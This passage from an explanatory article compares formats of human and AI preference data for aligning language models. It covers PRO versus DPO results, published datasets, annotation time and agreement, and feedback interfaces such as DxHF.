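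The basic formula treats every lower-ranked answer alike, even if one is nearly as good as the winner. Song and colleagues added a version that uses scores from a reward model to penalise much worse answers more than slightly worse ones.

They compared PRO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also trains the language model without a reward model but learns from pairs. They started with pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic, then made rankings of three by adding an answer from Alpaca, a small open model, or from ChatGPT. The scores below come from a separate reward model, and higher is better.

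| Training data | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| With an Alpaca answer added | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| With a ChatGPT answer added | 64.1 | 68.0 |

PRO was ahead in two of the three cases, by three or four points. Adding a ChatGPT answer raised both methods' scores by more than 11 points, so most of the improvement came from having a better answer to learn from, and less came from training on the whole ranking.

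The longer rankings also provide little evidence about human effort, because a reward model produced them. Song and colleagues considered it too slow and expensive to have people sort the enlarged sets.

### Which formats do developers use now?

Published data sets use several formats, and pairs remain common.

| Data | Year | What people did | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | 2022 | Chose one of two | about 160,000 pairs |
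| InstructGPT | 2022 | Ranked four to nine | 33,000 prompts |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Chose one of two | over 1 million pairs |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Graded the difference between two | 40,476 samples |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | Chose the best of four | 233,319 choices |

Community Alignment, the data set that accompanies *Cultivating Pluralism*, has 3,603 annotators in five countries. It appears to count each choice among four answers as one comparison, since the typical annotator made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations of two to four turns. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later split 3,144 of these choices into 9,432 pairs, three per choice. At that rate, the full data set would contain about 700,000 pairs.

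HelpSteer3-Preference gets more information from each pair by recording how much better one answer is. Annotators chose among six grades, from "much better" for the first answer to "much better" for the second, or rejected both. A choice among six grades can carry up to 2.6 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two answers, and annotators don't have to read any more text. Three to five people judged each pair and wrote a short justification.

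The largest AI companies' current practices are harder to establish. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, could count Anthropic's early comparisons because the company published them, but found no information on how much data was used for its later models. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data.

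Many recent data sets with several answers per prompt rely on AI judges. In *TaP* (2025), language models compare every pair of selected answers twice, with the order swapped, because they tend to favour an answer for its position. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses active learning to select pairs of answers, then a language model scores each answer for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) generates five answers to each of 4,000 prompts. With AI judges, human time no longer limits the use of larger sets, but the judges' biases matter. Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to prefer answers written by itself or by models trained to imitate it.

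### Has anyone measured the human time?

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators using two formats, neither of which was a ranking. The annotators read a source document, a difficult question and two long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average, around a hundred times as long as the 2017 contractors spent on a pair of robot clips. Annotators who also marked the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons, took 455 seconds, only 9% longer, so most of the time evidently went on reading and thinking.

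A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one. Each version and the one before it formed a training pair, with the newer version as the winner. Together with the original choice, this gave an average of 10.4 pairs from 455 seconds of work instead of one from 419. CH-Wang and colleagues themselves warn against simply counting pairs, and their results show why:

| Training data | Pairs | Rating by human judges |
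|---|---|---|
| Choices between two answers | 277 | 1,465 |
| Rewriting steps, reduced sample | 277 | 1,620 |
| All rewriting steps | 1,303 | 1,634 |

The ratings work like those in chess. A lead of 169 points means that people should prefer the best model's answer to that of the model trained on ordinary choices about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the lead is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Nearly all of this gain remained when the researchers used only 277 of the rewriting steps. Using almost five times as many pairs added 14 points, well within the margin of error. The gain came from the kind of pair, in which one answer is a corrected version of the other, rather than from the number of pairs.

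These pairs differ from those derived from a ranking, because nobody checked that each rewrite was better. But the experiment suggests another way to use reading time, since once someone has spent seven minutes on two answers, it takes little extra time to ask them what was wrong.

The evidence on agreement is more scattered. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the 2019 study, the researchers agreed on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their graded pairs, but only after keeping the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarding pairs with large disagreements. CH-Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.47 for choices between two long answers. The texts, people and calculations differ, so we can't tell from these numbers which format is most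 reliable.

### Interfaces that break answers into parts

If grouping whole answers is impractical, an interface can group parts of them. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses a language model to split two answers into short claims. The interface fades the less relevant claims, draws lines between similar claims in the two answers and labels each line with a keyword. The person can group the lines by keyword or sort the claims by relevance, but still chooses between just two answers.

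In a test, 160 people each judged five pairs with this tool and five with an ordinary display. Their choices matched the original labels in Anthropic's data 66.3% of the time with the tool and 61.6% without it, but each judgement took 18 seconds longer with the tool. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so by a rough calculation a judgement made with the tool carries twice as much information about the original label as an ordinary one. The tool would then be worth the extra time whenever an ordinary judgement takes more than 18 seconds. However, the original labels are themselves the choices of individual crowdworkers, and Shi and colleagues say the design is unsuited to judging tone, style or coherence.

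Shi (2026), a co-author of the groupwise article, compares six feedback interfaces in a table in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*. The two that let people judge groups are for reinforcement learning agents. In the three for language models, people choose between two texts or give a ranked list. Shi calls the table a preliminary exploration, so it doesn't prove that nobody has tried groups of texts.

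Generated images may suit group comparisons better than text does. Kompatscher and colleagues designed their system for behaviour shown as videos or images, and people can look at a still image much faster than they can read an answer. Several pictures made from the same short prompt fit on one screen, and a person could separate the blurred ones from the sharp ones almost at once. Checking whether each picture matches the prompt exactly would take longer, and a verdict on the group would again depend on whether the person had looked at every picture.
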